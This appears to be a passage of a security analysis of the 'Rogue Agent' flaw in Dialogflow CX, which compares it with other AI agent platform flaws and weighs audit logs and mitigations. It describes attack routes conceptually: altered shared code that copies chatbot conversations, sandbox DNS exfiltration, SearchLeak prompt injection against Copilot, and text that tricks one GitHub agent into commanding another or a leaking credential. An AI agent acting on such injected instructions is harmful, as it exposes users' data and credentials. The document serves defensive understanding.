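With a CVE, more companies might have heard about the flaw, though the service would have been no safer. A company that follows Google's bulletins but not the security press may never have learned that it had a reason to check its chatbots.

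### What the companies said about attacks

Varonis said it was "not aware of any exploitation in the wild" before the patch, and Google said it had "no known indication of customer compromise", but neither company claimed to have ruled out an attack.

Varonis worked only in its own Google Cloud environment, so it had little chance of finding an attack on someone else, and it does not describe searching other companies' records. Its statement may mean only that nobody had told it of an attack.

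Google's statement should count for more, because Google ran the environment and may have kept records that customers never saw. But it hasn't said whether it had such records, how far back they went or whether anyone searched them. It has given a little more detail in other cases. In October 2026, someone reported the theft or exposure of secret keys for certificates that many Google products had trusted. Google wrote that its security telemetry, the data it collects automatically to watch for attacks, showed no evidence of exploitation against customers' workloads. Google did not mention telemetry or any other source of evidence in its statement about Rogue Agent.

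### What a customer's logs could record

Two of Google Cloud's audit logs are relevant here. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, the Admin Activity log is always on and records changes to how a customer's resources are set up, such as someone receiving a new permission. The Data Access log includes people and programs creating, changing or reading the customer's own data. Google leaves this log off by default for every service except BigQuery, its database for large-scale analysis, because the records can take up a lot of space. Customers who switch it on may have to pay for the extra storage.

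Varonis and The Hacker News advise customers to look for playbook edits among log entries labelled "data write". Google Cloud's *Cloud Logging field definitions* explains that customers enable this category for Dialogflow in the Data Access log settings. A customer who had never changed those settings would therefore probably have had no record of playbook edits. Neither Varonis nor The Hacker News mentions this, so a company that followed their advice and found nothing might have wrongly concluded that nobody had tampered with its agents.

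With the log switched on, an entry would show which account had edited a playbook, when, and usually from which network address, but Varonis says that Google's logs do not capture the exact changes.

Suppose the log shows an edit on 10 December from the account of the contractor who looks after the retailer's opening-hours chatbot. The retailer could not tell from the entry whether the edit added the Christmas hours or malicious code. The entry might stand out if a thief had used the account from another country at three in the morning, but a malicious edit by the contractor during working hours would look like every other edit that month.

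The entry would also be about the opening-hours chatbot, even if the intruder was targeting the claims chatbot. Someone worried about the insurance conversations who searched only for edits to the claims chatbot would find nothing wrong.

### What the logs missed

Varonis found that the logs did not record what happened after the edit, including the change to the shared software and the code that an intruder had added to it. Customers had no other way to see the change or the code.

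The console was not much help either, because an intruder could have put the agent's original code block back. The agent would have looked normal to its developers while the altered software kept running. Restoring the code was also an edit, so it should have produced another log entry if the customer had logging switched on, but that entry would have been no more informative than the one for the first edit.

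Varonis writes that the altered software persisted in the environment, but does not say how long it would have lasted.

### How far back the logs go

Google Cloud keeps Data Access logs for 30 days by default. Customers can choose any period from 1 to 3,650 days, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*, but a company would need a reason to pay for longer retention.

If a company had switched the log on, kept the default retention period and read Varonis' report on the day it came out, its records would have gone back to about 7 June 2026. Google completed the fix on an unspecified day in June, so those records would have covered at most about three weeks of the time the company was at risk, and possibly none of it. The company would have needed 439 days of logs to see back to the release of code blocks.

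Companies are also losing the logs that would help show whether anyone used the flaw. By early December 2026, a company that keeps its logs for six months has none from before early June, so it has lost almost everything from before the complete fix.

### Was the attack invisible?

Varonis calls the attack "virtually undetectable". SecurityWeek reports that it was "completely invisible" because the change did not appear in logs. The Hacker News reports that the preparations left traces, so it considers the attack hard, "though not impossible", for customers to detect.

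The Hacker News has the most accurate description. SecurityWeek is right that the change to the shared software did not appear in customers' logs, but the playbook edit that preceded it could have. Varonis recommends searching the logs, which it probably wouldn't do if they could never show anything. Its advice also covers attackers who made mistakes, such as leaving malicious code in the agent or writing code that failed with an error message.

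An attack might also have left signs outside the logs. For example, a customer might have called to ask why the chatbot had asked for a password. Companies can also keep a history of their agents' conversations, though Varonis does not say whether a false reply would have appeared there.

Still, "invisible" is close to the truth for a company that had kept Google's default settings. It would have had no log of the edit and no view of the environment, and the console would have shown nothing unusual if the intruder had cleaned up afterwards. The company would have had to rely on Google or an alert user to notice the intrusion.

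### How much the lack of reported attacks proves

A lack of reports is good evidence that no attack happened only if an attack would probably have been reported. If someone copied a chatbot's conversations, the company would not find anything missing. A person whose password was stolen this way might discover the theft months later and have no reason to connect it with a question they had asked a chatbot about insurance.

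For these reasons, the lack of customer reports is weak evidence that no one used the flaw. Google's statement is further evidence, but its strength depends on what Google examined.

Widespread misuse seems unlikely, because an intruder needed an account that could edit a suitable agent and also had to know about a flaw that nobody had made public. Neither Google nor Varonis reports that anyone else had found it. An insider with such an account might have discovered the flaw by experimenting, as Varonis did, but most people who maintain a chatbot don't test the computer it runs on. The published evidence can't, however, rule out a single careful intruder at one company.

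### "No customer action is required"

Google told Axios that customers did not have to do anything. At about the same time, Varonis wrote that it and Google both recommended that customers audit their playbooks for suspicious edits, including past ones.

Google's statement is consistent with the advice to run an audit if Google was talking about the repair. Its bulletins use almost the same sentence for many flaws on its own servers, often followed by the patch date, and there it means that customers have no update to install. An audit deals with a separate problem, because the June fix could not undo any earlier theft, such as one in February.

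Google has sometimes explained this difference to customers. In June 2026, it announced a flaw in Firebase Studio, a tool for building apps, that let users download other customers' source code. Google wrote that no action was needed to fix the flaw, but that users who had stored sensitive information there might choose to replace their access keys as a precaution. Its statement to Axios about Rogue Agent includes no similar advice, although Varonis reported that Google recommends an audit.

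An audit makes sense for companies that used code blocks before Google fully fixed the flaw. Varonis suggests three checks, and The Hacker News also suggests reviewing who has edit permission.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review which people and programs have edit permission | Accounts with access they don't need | Accounts that have since lost the permission |
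| Search the logs for playbook edits by unusual users, or from unusual places or times | Misuse of a stolen account | An insider's ordinary-looking edits, and any edit the logs did not record or no longer hold |
| Read the error messages from failed requests | Malicious code that went wrong | Malicious code that worked |
| Compare each agent's current code blocks with the code its developers approved | Code that an intruder left behind | Code that an intruder removed |

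Before searching for edits, a company should check whether its Data Access log was on at the time, because switching it on now will record only future edits. The search for failed requests probably depends on the same log, because Varonis tells readers to look in a part of the record that only audit entries have. Someone with only Google's basic role for viewing logs could also see an empty result even though the entries exist, because that role doesn't give access to Data Access entries in their usual storage place.

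A company reviewing permissions can use the Admin Activity log to find people who gained or lost access, including a contractor who left before the fix. Google keeps log entries for a fixed 400 days, so in early December 2026 the log goes back to about the end of October 2025.

An unexplained edit would not prove an attack, so the company would have to ask the account's owner whether they had made the edit and what they had changed. If the answer was worrying, the company would have to ask Google what had happened in the environment, because the company could not inspect it directly.

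## How does this flaw compare with others in AI agent platforms?

Rogue Agent most resembles two earlier flaws in Dialogflow CX. Each let someone who could edit one part of one agent gain control over other things in the project. Rogue Agent partly overlaps with other flaws at Google and Amazon, because they involved agents with overly broad permissions or code that could reach further than the provider had told customers. It has least in common with prompt injection, the technique behind many recent AI security flaws.

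### Editing rights that carried extra power

A Dialogflow CX chatbot can use a webhook or a tool to get information from another program, such as the number of blue shirts in stock. The other program may require proof of who sent the request. Google used to let developers use a token for Dialogflow's service agent as that proof. A service agent is an account that Google manages so that one of its services can work with a customer's resources. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse*, an October 2025 advisory from the security company Tenable, says the account had broad permissions across various Google Cloud services. A developer who chose this option could therefore act with more permissions than anyone had meant to give them.

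Google fixed the webhook version of this problem first, in February 2025. According to the record for CVE-2025-12952 in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, someone who could edit an agent's webhooks could gain access to resources across the project. The record's title names the Webhook Admin role, which sounds limited to webhooks. Google published the record in December 2025 with a high severity score of 8.7 out of 10, and it credits a finder who goes by "asterfiester".

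The record describes the harm vaguely, mentioning unauthorised management of resources, unexpected costs and exhausted capacity, but not conversations or customer data. Google nevertheless rated the impact on confidentiality as high.

Liv Matan of Tenable found a similar problem in tools. Someone with permission to edit an agent's tools could use the service agent to call programs on Cloud Run, or on Google's similar service Cloud Functions, without permission to call them directly. Tenable reported this on 10 June 2025. Two days later, Google Cloud announced that webhooks and tools could no longer use the service agent's access tokens. It had emailed customers about the change earlier in the year, so Tenable's report can't have prompted it.

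The announced change covered only access tokens, which let their holder act, but Matan's finding involved an ID token, which identifies the caller to the receiving program. Google was still working on a fix in late August and marked the flaw as fixed on 11 October, four months after the report. On 23 October, the day Tenable published, Google announced that customers could configure service accounts for both webhooks and tools.

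It's hard to tell how serious the tools flaw was. Tenable calls it "critical" in the advisory's first sentence but rates its risk "Low". Google graded it S1 and paid a bounty. In September, Google clarified the impact after running its own tests. That may explain the low rating, though Tenable doesn't say so.

An administrator could easily have misjudged either permission, as with dialogflow.playbooks.update, because the names suggested only that the holder could change webhooks, tools or playbooks, and not that they could affect the rest of the project. The webhook and tools flaws let an editor use a powerful account, whereas Rogue Agent let an editor alter software that several agents shared, so withdrawing the tokens could not have prevented Rogue Agent. Google had fixed the webhook flaw only two months before it released code blocks.

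The playbook import flaw that Google patched in March 2026 had a simpler cause than Rogue Agent, a missing authorization check. NVD lists Google's score for it as 9.4, or critical. Google rated the import and webhook flaws the same except for damage beyond Dialogflow CX, which it rated high for the import flaw and nonexistent for the webhook flaw. Both flaws, like Rogue Agent, required an account with few privileges. If Google had scored Rogue Agent, the score would probably have been similar, but this is a guess.

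### Agents with too much access by default

Vertex AI, Google's general toolkit for building with AI models, includes Agent Engine, a service that hosts agents developers have programmed themselves. In the 2026 study *Double Agents*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, deployed an agent it had built to misbehave. The agent obtained the credentials of the service agent that Google had assigned to it. With these, the researchers could read everything in the customer project's Cloud Storage, where companies keep files, and download restricted software that Google uses to run Agent Engine.

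Google had given the account these permissions by default, so the researchers could read the files without defeating the permission system. They also found the name of another restricted Google store but couldn't open it. The default settings listed Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive among the services the agent's credentials might cover, but did not grant the separate permissions needed to use them.

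An attacker would have had to take over a company's agent or get the company to deploy a malicious one. Unit 42 worries about the second possibility because developers often share agents, and someone could disguise a malicious agent as a helpful one. Google responded by documenting the accounts more clearly and advising customers to replace the default account with one that has only the permissions the agent needs. It also changed the deployment process and told Unit 42 that the service agent could not alter the software Google runs in production.

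The study shows how serious one of Varonis' lesser findings, the exposed Google credentials, could have been. Agent Engine's account could read all of a customer's stored files because Google had given it broader permissions than Dialogflow's account, which could do very little.

Agent God Mode, a weakness that Unit 42 found in Bedrock AgentCore, comes closer to Rogue Agent in its reach. AgentCore is a platform for AI agents from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its starter toolkit sets up permissions automatically so that developers can start quickly. Unit 42 found that an attacker who compromised one agent could use these permissions to compromise every other AgentCore agent in the same AWS account. For example, the attacker could read the other agents' memories, the information they keep for later use.

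Ori Hadad of Unit 42 published the finding on 8 April 2026, according to *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*, a summary by the security vendor SecureW2. AWS replied that the automatic roles "should never be used in a production system". The advice is sensible, but people tend to keep a toolkit's defaults after the trial period, especially if the agent works.

In both cases, one agent could put other agents at risk. AgentCore customers could do more to prevent this, because they could replace the automatic permissions with narrower ones. A Dialogflow customer who had already limited a contractor to one agent could not narrow the contractor's permissions further without stopping them from editing playbooks.

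### Code that was less isolated than promised

AgentCore also includes Code Interpreter, which runs code for an agent, for instance to calculate averages from a spreadsheet. Customers could choose a "sandbox" setting that was supposed to cut this code off from the internet, and AWS originally promised "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that the code could still look up internet addresses by name. The researchers used these lookups to send commands in and get files out.

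An attacker first needed to get code running in the interpreter. BeyondTrust, a security company, argues that this may not be difficult, because the agent itself may write the code and an attacker might influence the agent through prompt injection. What the attacker could steal then depended on the permissions the customer had given the interpreter. BeyondTrust also criticises the starter toolkit's default role, which could read all of a customer's files in Amazon's storage service, S3, and had full access to the customer's stored passwords and keys.

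AWS changed its plans for fixing the gap several times. BeyondTrust reported it on 1 September 2025. AWS released a fix on 1 November, but had withdrawn it by 17 November and promised a sturdier one. On 23 December it decided to rewrite its description of the sandbox instead of fixing the gap. A week later it gave the researcher a $100 gift card. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. AWS had defended the lookups as necessary for reaching S3 and said publicly that its services were "operating as expected", but it closed the gap in mid-April.

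Unit 42 reported the same gap to AWS on 17 November 2025, the day AWS told BeyondTrust that it had withdrawn the fix. Unit 42 also found that a common type of web flaw in an agent could have exposed the agent's credentials. AWS tightened the default settings for new agents in February 2026. Unit 42 published its report on 7 April 2026, according to Gebala's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*.

The sandbox gap in AgentCore resembles the way Dialogflow code blocks could bypass a Google customer's network perimeter. In both cases, code could send data out when the customer had reason to believe it couldn't. Dialogflow's gap was wider because code blocks had an ordinary open connection to the internet, whereas AgentCore blocked direct connections and allowed only the lookups.

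AgentCore did better at keeping one agent's code away from another's. AWS runs each session in its own small virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from its neighbours. BeyondTrust praises this isolation as more solid than what other companies hosting agents provide. Separate machines are meant to prevent what happened in Dialogflow CX, where agents shared software that one of them could rewrite. None of the other cases compared here involved that kind of sharing.

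### Models misled by text

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can confuse the two. If someone asks a model to summarise an email, the model may follow a command that the sender wrote in it. This is called prompt injection, and an attacker may not need an account to attempt it.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published three weeks before the Rogue Agent report, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, an assistant that can search a company's emails, calendars and files. The victim had to click one link, which led to a genuine Microsoft address but contained instructions for Copilot. Copilot then searched with the victim's permissions, and the attacker could receive what it found, such as a security code in the subject line of an email. Microsoft assigned the flaw a CVE on 4 June and rated it critical, according to The Next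 Web. It has since fixed the flaw.

The researchers had to mislead Copilot and also exploit two conventional web flaws to get the information out. Varonis writes that the attack would have failed if any one of the three had been missing. Microsoft could therefore have stopped this particular theft by repairing either web flaw, even if Copilot had gone on obeying instructions in links.

Prompt injection also affected AI agents that helped Google maintain the code for its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes the flaws, which the security company Pillar Security reported to Google in June. They were in the agents that worked on the code on GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together, and not in the toolkit that customers use. One agent read suggestions from the public and posted comments from an account that a second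 agent trusted. The second agent took commands only from trusted people, but an outsider could write a suggestion that misled the first agent into giving the second a command.

Lisichkin tested this in a copy of Google's setup. An attacker could have faked a discussion to make a harmful change to the toolkit look as if it had passed review. A person would still have had to accept the change, so Google declined to pay a reward, but it credited the finding and tightened the automation.

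A second report came three days after the first and covered newer agents working on the same code. It looks more serious, because text written by an outsider could have led to the theft of credentials, including a key to one of Google's own cloud projects. Google had removed the affected automation by 2 July and confirmed the fix on 21 July. It considered the risk smaller than it first appeared, because an attacker would have had to get past a further internal review to reach the toolkit's code.

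Lisichkin calls this the first practical, real-world case of someone using one AI agent to attack another in a production system. "Real-world" somewhat overstates it, because the test took place in a copy. But the agents were actually in use on Google's code, and Lisichkin saw signs that other people had been trying to mislead them.

In both the GitHub attack and Rogue Agent, a person with little access could use one agent to affect another. SearchLeak's victims, like a chatbot's users, were on a genuine company's website, so the address gave them no reason for suspicion. But Rogue Agent began with an edit by someone who had permission to make it, while the GitHub and Copilot attacks began with text written by a stranger.

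### Why prompt injection defences would not have stopped Rogue Agent

Google already offered such defences in Dialogflow CX. Google Cloud introduced security checks against prompt injection in September 2024 and added more prompt controls in September 2025, two months before Varonis reported the flaw.

These checks are meant to catch text that tries to mislead a model, but Rogue Agent "did not touch the model at all", according to The Hacker News. Users would have written ordinary messages about shirts or insurance claims, so a filter reading those messages would have found nothing malicious. A model that no one could trick would not have helped either, because the altered software could copy conversations and send replies without the model.

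Google lets customers block harmful content and banned phrases in a chatbot's replies, but neither Google nor Varonis says whether these filters examined replies that code had set. Even if they did, a bank's legitimate chatbot might also ask a customer to sign in again, so a company could hardly ban such requests without breaking its own login. Filtering replies also would not have stopped someone from copying conversations.

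Giving each agent its own environment, the obvious repair for Rogue Agent, would not have helped against prompt injection. It would not have stopped SearchLeak, for example, because Copilot was using permissions that the victim had. A company that tests its chatbots only by trying to trick them could miss a flaw like Rogue Agent.

### Is there one cause behind them all?

Constantin (2026) argues in *AI agent security* that four attacks on AI agents, which researchers published over about ten days in July, share the same flaw. Constantin's explanation is that once people give a model a memory, the power to act, and access to their email and calendar, others can exploit its mistakes.

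This explains why the attacks matter better than it explains how they happened. In Constantin's first example, Manifold Security found that any extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail. Claude's extension waited for a click before starting certain tasks but didn't check whether the click came from the user. That is an ordinary programming mistake that a better model would not have corrected.

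No single repair would deal with most of these flaws, which suggests that they don't share one cause. Narrower default permissions would have limited the damage on Agent Engine and AgentCore, but the Google account in Dialogflow's environment already had narrow permissions, and users' conversations were still at risk. Blocking the lookups closed the gap in AWS's sandbox but would not have stopped an outsider from misleading the agents on GitHub.

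More of the cases fit an older idea in computer security, the "confused deputy", which is a program that misuses its considerable authority on behalf of someone who has less. Copilot and the agents on GitHub were confused deputies, and so was Dialogflow's service agent in the webhook and tools flaws. Rogue Agent fits only loosely. The shared software had access to several agents' conversations, but the intruder replaced part of it instead of getting it to misuse that access. The AWS sandbox doesn't fit at all, because the code in it had a way out.

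Lisichkin argues that each part of the GitHub setup was defensible by itself, and blames the way the parts combined. Unit 42 also warns that components can work as designed and still create risks together. This explanation partly fits Rogue Agent, since it's reasonable to let developers add code and to run a small team's code in one place, but it's harder to defend letting that code rewrite system files. The explanation doesn't fit the import flaw, because Google had left a check out of a single function. It also applies to so many security failures that it does little to help engineers decide what to repair.

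### Why the cases can't rank the platforms

Five of the eight other cases here involve Google, mostly because the comparison began with a flaw in a Google product. Researchers choose which services to examine, and many work for companies that sell protection against what they find. A provider that pays for reports and publishes CVE records may also have a longer list of known flaws than one that does neither. Far fewer people might have heard of the gap in AWS's sandbox if BeyondTrust had kept quiet when AWS decided not to fix it.

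Repair times are not a much better measure. AWS took about seven and a half months to close the sandbox gap, about as long as Google took to fix Rogue Agent. Google dealt with both reports about its GitHub agents in less than two months, but it could simply remove some of that automation. Removing code blocks from Dialogflow CX would have broken customers' chatbots.

There is also little evidence of actual attacks to compare. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists exploitation of the webhook and import flaws as "none" in the records in GCVE and GCVE (2026). It made the webhook assessment on the day Google published that flaw's record.

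The table groups the cases by the safeguard that failed. Rogue Agent's row lists two because the flaw involved misleading editing rights and weak isolation.

| Safeguard that failed | Case | Finder and publication date | Access needed | Reach | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on editing rights | Dialogflow webhooks | "asterfiester", December 2025 | Editing one agent's webhooks | Resources across the project | Fixed in February 2025 |
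| Limits on editing rights | Dialogflow tools | Tenable, October 2025 | Editing an agent's tools | Programs the editor had no right to call | Fixed in October 2025 |
| Limits on editing rights | Dialogflow playbook import | Sreeram KL, May 2026 | An account with certain roles | Possibly the whole project | Fixed in March 2026 |
| Limits on editing rights; isolation | Rogue Agent | Varonis, July 2026 | Editing one agent's playbooks | Other agents with code blocks in the project | Fixed in April and June 2026 |
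| Default permissions | Vertex AI Agent Engine | Unit 42, 2026 | Control of a deployed agent | The project's stored files and some restricted Google software | Clearer documentation, changed deployment, advice to use a narrower account |
| Default permissions | AgentCore starter toolkit | Unit 42, April 2026 | Control of one agent | Every AgentCore agent in the AWS account | Advice not to use the default roles in production |
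| Isolation | AgentCore sandbox | BeyondTrust, March 2026; Unit 42, April 2026 | Running code in the interpreter | Data the interpreter could read | First fix withdrawn, documentation changed, gap closed in April 2026 |
| Resistance to misleading text | Agents maintaining Google's Agent Development Kit | Lisichkin, August 2026 | Posting text on a public site | Reviews of the toolkit's code, and some Google credentials | Automation tightened or removed by July 2026 |
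| Resistance to misleading text | SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Varonis, June 2026 | One click by the victim | Whatever the victim could read through Copilot | Fixed, with a CVE |

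## What would have limited the damage?

Isolating each agent's code would have limited the damage most, and only Google could have done that. Customers could have reduced the number of people able to start an attack, or put unrelated chatbots in separate projects so that an intruder could reach fewer of them. Nobody has published a test of these measures against Rogue Agent, so the case for them rests mostly on Varonis' account of how the flaw worked. Google's fix is the only remedy known to have worked, and Google hasn't said what it changed.

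### Fewer editors

The Hacker News advises companies to treat permission to edit an agent as permission to run code. A company that had done this would have given edit permission only to people it trusted with its other software, which might have ruled out copywriters and short-term contractors. Criminals would have had fewer useful accounts to steal, and fewer insiders could have misused their access, but each remaining editor could have done as much harm as before.

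A company could also have kept some editors away from playbooks. If the retailer with three chatbots had built its opening-hours chatbot from flows, which are probably good enough for that purpose, it could have made the contractor a flow editor. Based on Google's summary of that role, the contractor could then have added the Christmas hours but not code.

Limiting an editor to one agent did not contain the flaw, because the limit did not apply to code already running in the shared environment. The limit was still useful because it stopped people from editing other agents in the ordinary way.

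### A second person to check changes

Dialogflow CX keeps versions of playbooks and can export an agent to Git, a system that programmers use to record and compare changes. Google Cloud says it extended versioning to tools and added support for more Git providers in March 2025. A company could use these features to have a colleague check each change before customers see it. That colleague might well have questioned unfamiliar code in a chatbot that only gives opening hours.

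Requiring a second person to approve changes works only if editors can't skip that step. Anyone with edit permission can save a change directly, so a dishonest editor could ignore a rule that existed only in the staff handbook. A company could take the permission away from individuals and give it to a service account that loads approved changes. Someone would then have to maintain that system and protect its account, and even correcting a spelling mistake in a greeting might have to wait until a second person was free.

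The check would also have needed to come early. Google Cloud tells developers to debug code blocks by running them in the simulator, a test chat inside the console. Varonis does not say whether these tests used the same environment as live conversations. If they did, a check just before release could have come too late.

### Separate projects

Varonis reported that agents could affect others in the same project, but it reported no case of one crossing into another project. On the published evidence, if the retailer had put its claims chatbot in a separate project, the contractor's code would have had no shared environment through which to reach it. For customers who wanted to keep using code blocks, separate projects would probably have protected other chatbots better than any other available measure. However, Varonis did not publish a test of this measure, and it would not have protected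 the opening-hours chatbot or closed the open internet connection.

Separate projects make the most sense for chatbots with different editors, especially if one chatbot handles much more sensitive information than the others, so not every chatbot needs its own project.

Using separate projects would mostly add administrative work. According to Google Cloud, a company that wants to use one service account in several projects has to add it to each of them. The settings for removing sensitive information from records, and for how long to keep those records, also belong to a single project and region, according to Google Cloud's *Security settings*. The retailer would have to recreate these settings for each new project, although the whole organisation could share the templates that define what counts as sensitive.

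If nobody chooses security settings for an agent, Dialogflow removes nothing from its records. A team that moved the claims chatbot to a new project without choosing these settings would have protected customers from other chatbots' editors but left policy numbers in the logs.

Before July 2026, few customers had a reason to do this work, and it would be unfair to call a company careless for relying on the limits Google offered within a project.

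### Keeping sensitive data out of conversations

Google's redaction feature, which removes sensitive details from Dialogflow's records, would not have stopped Rogue Agent. In a Google Cloud demonstration, the feature removes sensitive information before it reaches the logs, but the chatbot can still use it. An intruder who controlled the software behind the chatbot would have been reading the conversation before the details were removed.

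Storing conversations for less time would not have limited the access Varonis reported, which was only to conversations in progress. It would help if someone broke into the stored records. Dialogflow keeps most conversation data for 365 days by default, and customers can choose a shorter period.

A company could instead have designed its chatbot to ask for less, which would have left an intruder less to copy. The claims chatbot could take a policy number and then send the customer to a secure page for bank details, so that the details never entered the conversation. But customers often volunteer more than a chatbot asks for, and the intruder could have made the chatbot ask for the bank details anyway. The customer would also have to open an extra page, which is awkward on a telephone line.

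### What only Google could change

Google now sells a feature that addresses all the main weaknesses Varonis found in the environment. Google employees Pei and Block (2026) introduced it in *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes*, two days after Varonis published its report. It lets developers run code they don't trust in a sandbox, a confined space that keeps the code from endangering their main program, data or credentials. Google has not linked the feature to Rogue Agent or said whether Dialogflow CX uses it.

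The table compares Varonis' findings with the default settings described in Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run*, the current guide to the feature. The last column is an inference, because neither company has published a test of these sandboxes against the flaw.

| What Varonis found in Dialogflow | Default in a Cloud Run sandbox | Likely effect on Rogue Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' code blocks shared an environment | Each sandbox is isolated from the others and from the main program | The intruder could have affected only the agent they could already edit |
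| Code could rewrite the shared software | Code can read the main program's files but not change them | The change at the centre of the attack would have failed |
| Code could contact outside computers freely | Google blocks all outgoing traffic | Code could not have sent conversations straight to an outside server |
| Code could obtain credentials for a Google account | Code can't reach the server that issues them | Little difference to users, because the account had few privileges |
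| Customers' logs missed changes inside the environment | Google logs when each sandbox starts and stops | Perhaps a clue for investigators, but no record of what the code did |

The first two rows matter most to people using other chatbots. Isolation is the stronger of the two because it would also have protected those chatbots from other faults in a shared environment, including any still undiscovered.

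Google's guide already ruled out direct connections from code blocks, so blocking outgoing traffic would have broken only chatbots that ignored this rule. A complete block is also safer than a list of approved destinations. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's security testers got a company's AI assistant to copy private code to a GitHub account they controlled. The connection was allowed because the company had approved GitHub as a destination.

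Developers can loosen the sandbox defaults by allowing outgoing traffic or letting code write to a shared folder, and a team in a hurry might do both to make a program work. A provider's description of a sandbox can also be wrong, as the gap in Amazon's AgentCore showed.

### What isolation costs

Starting a separate environment takes time. In Google's example, a Cloud Run service started, ran and stopped 1,000 sandboxes with an average delay of 500 milliseconds, according to IT Brief New Zealand. That delay hardly matters in a text chat, but a telephone chatbot that ran code three times before answering could add a second and a half of silence if each run needed a new sandbox.

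Developers can avoid some of this delay by keeping a sandbox open and reusing it, perhaps for one whole conversation. But sandboxes use the processor and memory of the program that starts them, according to Google Cloud's *Configure sandboxes for services*. Keeping many open could therefore make the service more expensive to run.

On 10 September 2025, two months before Varonis reported the flaw to it, Google released a preview of similar isolated code execution for Agent Engine, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Agent Builder release notes*. Google Cloud's *Code Execution* says that these sandboxes start and run code in under a second and have a limited file system and no network access. Developers can't install their own software libraries in them, which would be a problem for a team that relied on an unusual one.

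This makes it hard to argue that isolation was too slow or too difficult for an AI agent service in late 2025. But it doesn't show how much work Google would have needed to add isolation to Dialogflow CX, where customers already had chatbots running. Code blocks were five months old when the preview came out, so the engineers who designed them may not have had this system.

### A separate permission for code

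Google could also have let people edit a playbook's wording but not its code, by requiring a second permission for any request that changes the code block. According to Google, the code block is an optional field in the playbook's record, which means many playbooks work without one.

Google did something comparable in Dialogflow ES, the simpler version of the service. In August 2021, its *release notes* announced separate permissions for viewing and changing fulfilment, the part of a chatbot that connects it to a program. Customers with custom roles had less than two weeks to add the new permissions before the change took effect. Customers using Google's ready-made roles did not have to do anything.

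ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office tasks, divides permissions for similar work more finely. It also calls its sets of steps playbooks. According to its *Playbooks roles*, one role lets people edit playbooks but only view the definitions of the activities in them, while another lets people edit those definitions. Google's access guide describes custom roles for the tools that playbooks use, but mentions no separate permission for code blocks.

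This would be hardest on small teams. A copywriter who wanted to change "good morning" to "hello" might have to wait for a developer if the greeting was in a code block. Google would also have to change how it saves playbooks. Otherwise, a copywriter's program that sent back the whole playbook could get an error even if it left the code unchanged.

A second permission would have made an attack less likely, but a malicious developer could still have added code and done just as much harm. Isolation would have reduced that harm even if administrators had chosen the wrong role, so it was the more important fix. A company that runs sensitive chatbots would benefit from both.

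### Who should secure an agent platform?

Matthew Radolec of Varonis told Axios that companies are adopting AI tools faster than technology companies can fully secure them. Rogue Agent fits that description, since Varonis found that Google had released code blocks without enforcing their documented limits. But one flaw can't show that the whole industry is moving too fast, and writable system files were a known risk long before chatbots used language models. Pogorelec reports that Mandiant's testers still find improper file permissions and inadequate access controls in companies' AI systems.

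Varonis also has a commercial interest in its recommendations. It concludes in its report that companies "must" add two kinds of monitoring product when logs are not enough. One kind tracks each account's normal behavior and raises an alarm when it changes. This might have detected a stolen account editing a playbook at an unusual hour, if the customer had switched on the right log. The other kind checks a customer's settings against recommended practice and might have found people with unnecessary edit permission. Neither could have detected the altered software inside Google's environment, and no setting available to customers would have isolated agents within a project. Varonis does not report testing either kind of product against the flaw.

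Google had published its approach to securing AI agents seven weeks after it released code blocks. *How Google secures AI Agents* (Chuvakin, 2025) sets out three principles: people must control agents, agents must have limited powers, and their actions must be observable. Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, recommends combining fixed rules with defences that use an AI model's reasoning, so that one can catch what the other misses. A fixed rule might stop an agent from deleting a company's databases even if someone has tricked its model.

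Much of this advice is about agents that make bad decisions, and Rogue Agent did not involve one. The principle of limited powers is the most relevant, if it also applies to the code that customers add to an agent. Chuvakin writes that security leaders are often surprised by how much it still helps to give each agent only the permissions it needs, a "1980s-style" control. The protection missing from Dialogflow CX was about as traditional.

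The principle of observable actions would also have helped customers, though only after an attack had begun. *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that more than a year later, Google Cloud's security chief, Chris Betz, was still most concerned with being able to trace, audit and reverse everything an agent does. In a September report on AI risk, Mandiant (2026) similarly recommends monitoring AI systems' behavior in real time. Dialogflow customers could not do this for the environment that ran their code blocks.

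Google was mostly responsible for this flaw, because even a company that had restricted every contractor to one agent and put a network perimeter around its data could have lost its customers' conversations. Customers were responsible for choosing their editors, and some may have chosen too many.
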